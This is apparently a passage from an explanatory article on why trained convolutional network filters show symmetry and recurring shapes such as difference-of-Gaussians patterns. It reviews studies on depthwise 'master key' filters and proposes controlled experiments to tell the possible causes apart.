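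The symmetry was consistently high in classifiers of several designs, including VGG, ResNet and Inception, trained on ImageNet, CIFAR and Places365 (a dataset of scene photographs). First layers usually scored lower than later ones, and ResNets had sharp drops at or near stride-2 layers. An untrained VGG-16 did not have the symmetry, so training must produce it. A VGG-16 trained to count heads did not develop high symmetry, but one trained to read house numbers did in most layers.

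Alsallakh and colleagues suggest that symmetry helps when rotating an image doesn't change its label. The house numbers count against this, since a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9. The team also observed that random left-right flips during training increased symmetry, and that drastically shrinking a network reduced it. Flips make every picture and its mirror image equally likely, so if the network's design treats left and right alike, neither the data nor the design favours one side. That doesn't explain symmetry between top and bottom, and the team leaves open how much of the symmetry comes from the data.

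They also found a practical benefit in a network that labels every pixel of an image. Replacing zero padding with a method that treats the border as missing data made the network's filters more symmetric. When they flipped an image, 93.6% of pixels kept the label the network had given them in the unflipped image, up from 91.4% with zero padding. But the new padding also directly changes how the network handles borders, so the more symmetric filters may not account for all of the improvement.

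### Shapes that recur across models

A depthwise separable layer applies one grid of weights to each input channel, then mixes the channels with 1×1 filters. Each depthwise filter can therefore be drawn as one picture, even deep in the network.

In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) collected more than a million depthwise filters in each of two sizes, 5×5 and 7×7, from models trained on ImageNet. They trained an autoencoder to compress each filter to one number and reconstruct the filter from it. Varying this number produced a continuous range of shapes, which they divided into clusters by eye. Many resemble a difference of Gaussians, a smooth centre-surround filter made by subtracting a wide bump from a narrower one. Others resemble edges, lines or crosses.

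These shapes matched 97% of the filters in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, 81% in HorNet Tiny and 57% in a ConvMixer network. A 7×7 filter counted as a match if its cosine similarity with a reconstructed shape was above 0.7. At that threshold, the shape explains only about half the variation in the filter's weights, but a random 7×7 grid would almost never pass. Ordinary convolutional filters from VGG, ResNet and DenseNet models, also trained on ImageNet, showed no clear pattern across their layers. The architecture therefore affects whether the shapes appear, or at least whether people can see them.

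Training data may matter too. A ConvMixer trained on only ten ImageNet classes had no clear patterns in its filters, which Babaiee and colleagues take as a hint that the patterns depend on general learning rather than memorisation. However, the patterns may have been missing because training was too short. Ten classes contain about 12,000 images, so 200 passes amount to 2.4 million image presentations. In the full training run, few filters had taken on the recurring shapes after five passes through all of ImageNet, which amount to about 6 million presentations.

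A trained filter can also owe its shape largely to its starting weights. In a single run, the team started a ConvMixer with difference-of-Gaussians shapes. After 50 passes through the data, 96% of its filters matched the clusters, and the proportions of the shapes had changed little. Accuracy was 69.0%, compared with 66.4% from an ordinary random start.

An odd shape, a solid square near the upper left or lower right corner, appeared only in 5×5 filters. Most models with filters of this size had it in one or two layers. EfficientNet-B4 produced it from two different random initializations, so a particular initialization is unlikely to be the cause. The team suspects that the small filter size causes it.

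Stride is another possible explanation, because the layer where EfficientNet-B4 has most of its squares uses a stride of 2. Each output then represents two pixels in each direction, and their midpoint falls between them. A 5×5 filter is centred on one of the two, so a block that covers both evenly has to sit off-centre. Software libraries differ in which pixel they choose, which might explain why the corner varies between models. This is an inference from the geometry. An easy test is to move the extra padding to the other side, which should move the square to the opposite corner.

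Later papers from the same group tested whether the recurring filters are interchangeable. *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (2024) copied depthwise filters from one trained network to another, froze them and trained the remaining weights. Filters from a ConvNeXt trained on the man-made objects in ImageNet gave the same accuracy on natural objects (86.9%) as filters trained on natural objects. Shuffling the copied filters across layers lowered accuracy only to 86.2%.

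Filters from larger datasets generally transferred better, even to images of a different subject. Filters learned from 50,000 sketches gave 63.9% accuracy on photographs of pets, while filters learned from about 4,000 pet photographs gave 52.4%. The recurring shapes evidently don't depend much on the subject of the images.

*The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (2025) reduces the set to eight filters. The researchers replaced every depthwise filter in a trained network with whichever of the eight fitted best after multiplying it by one number and adding another. Without retraining, this lowered the accuracy of ConvNeXt V2 Huge from 86.3% to 82.8%, whereas using eight random filters lowered it to 0.1%. The trained filters are therefore much closer to these eight shapes than to arbitrary ones.

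The researchers also froze the eight filters from the start and trained the rest of the network. ConvNeXt V2 Tiny reached 82.7%, compared with 82.5% for ordinary training. This shows that eight shapes are enough, but not that it has to be these eight, because the comparison doesn't include networks trained from the start with eight frozen random filters. That control is important because deep VGG networks did almost as well with a random first layer as with a trained one.

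When the same shapes recur in independently trained models, a shared cause is much more likely than chance. There are several possible causes, because the models all learn from images in which neighbouring pixels are correlated, apply one small grid to each channel, and adjust their weights by similar algorithms from similar random starts. The recurring shapes alone can't distinguish between these causes, and neither can the energy profile's consistency across networks. A mathematical description of the shapes, such as the idealised receptive fields in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025), can't distinguish between them either.

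Training a depthwise network on scrambled images would show whether the edge-like shapes still appear. That would be more informative than looking for centre-surround filters. VGG11 learned those even from scrambled photographs, so finding them in a depthwise network wouldn't be evidence of natural spatial order.

### Matching each suspected cause to a test

Before training anything new, it's worth comparing the filters with their starting weights, computing each layer's average filter and running a uniform image through the network. If these checks suggest a cause other than the arrangement of the pixels, we can change only that and retrain.

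| Suspected cause | Change to make | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven padding | Use mirror padding, or an image size that makes zero padding even | The average filter becomes more symmetric |
| Pooling | Replace global average pooling with a fully connected layer | Bands weaken or disappear |
| Filter size | Train with larger filters | The shape grows with the filter, or moves to its centre |
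| Initialisation | Start from a different distribution of weights | The trained filters keep features of the new start |
| Direction in the images | Rotate every training and test image by 90° | The pattern turns by 90° |

There is already some evidence against a simple explanation based on filter size. Babaiee and colleagues found difference-of-Gaussians shapes in a network with 27×27 filters, but the shapes occupied only a small area in the middle, so the size of the filter didn't set the size of the shape.

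As in a permutation test, each comparison needs several networks and a measure chosen in advance. To measure bands, we could subtract the variance of a filter's column averages from the variance of its row averages. The result is positive for horizontal bands and negative for vertical ones, so its sign should reverse when we rotate the images.

If two causes might work together, we should test them in combination. For bands, this means training on upright and rotated images, each with and without global average pooling. If the bands turn with the images when pooling is present and don't form in either orientation when it's absent, then the images determine their direction, but whether they form depends on the pooling.
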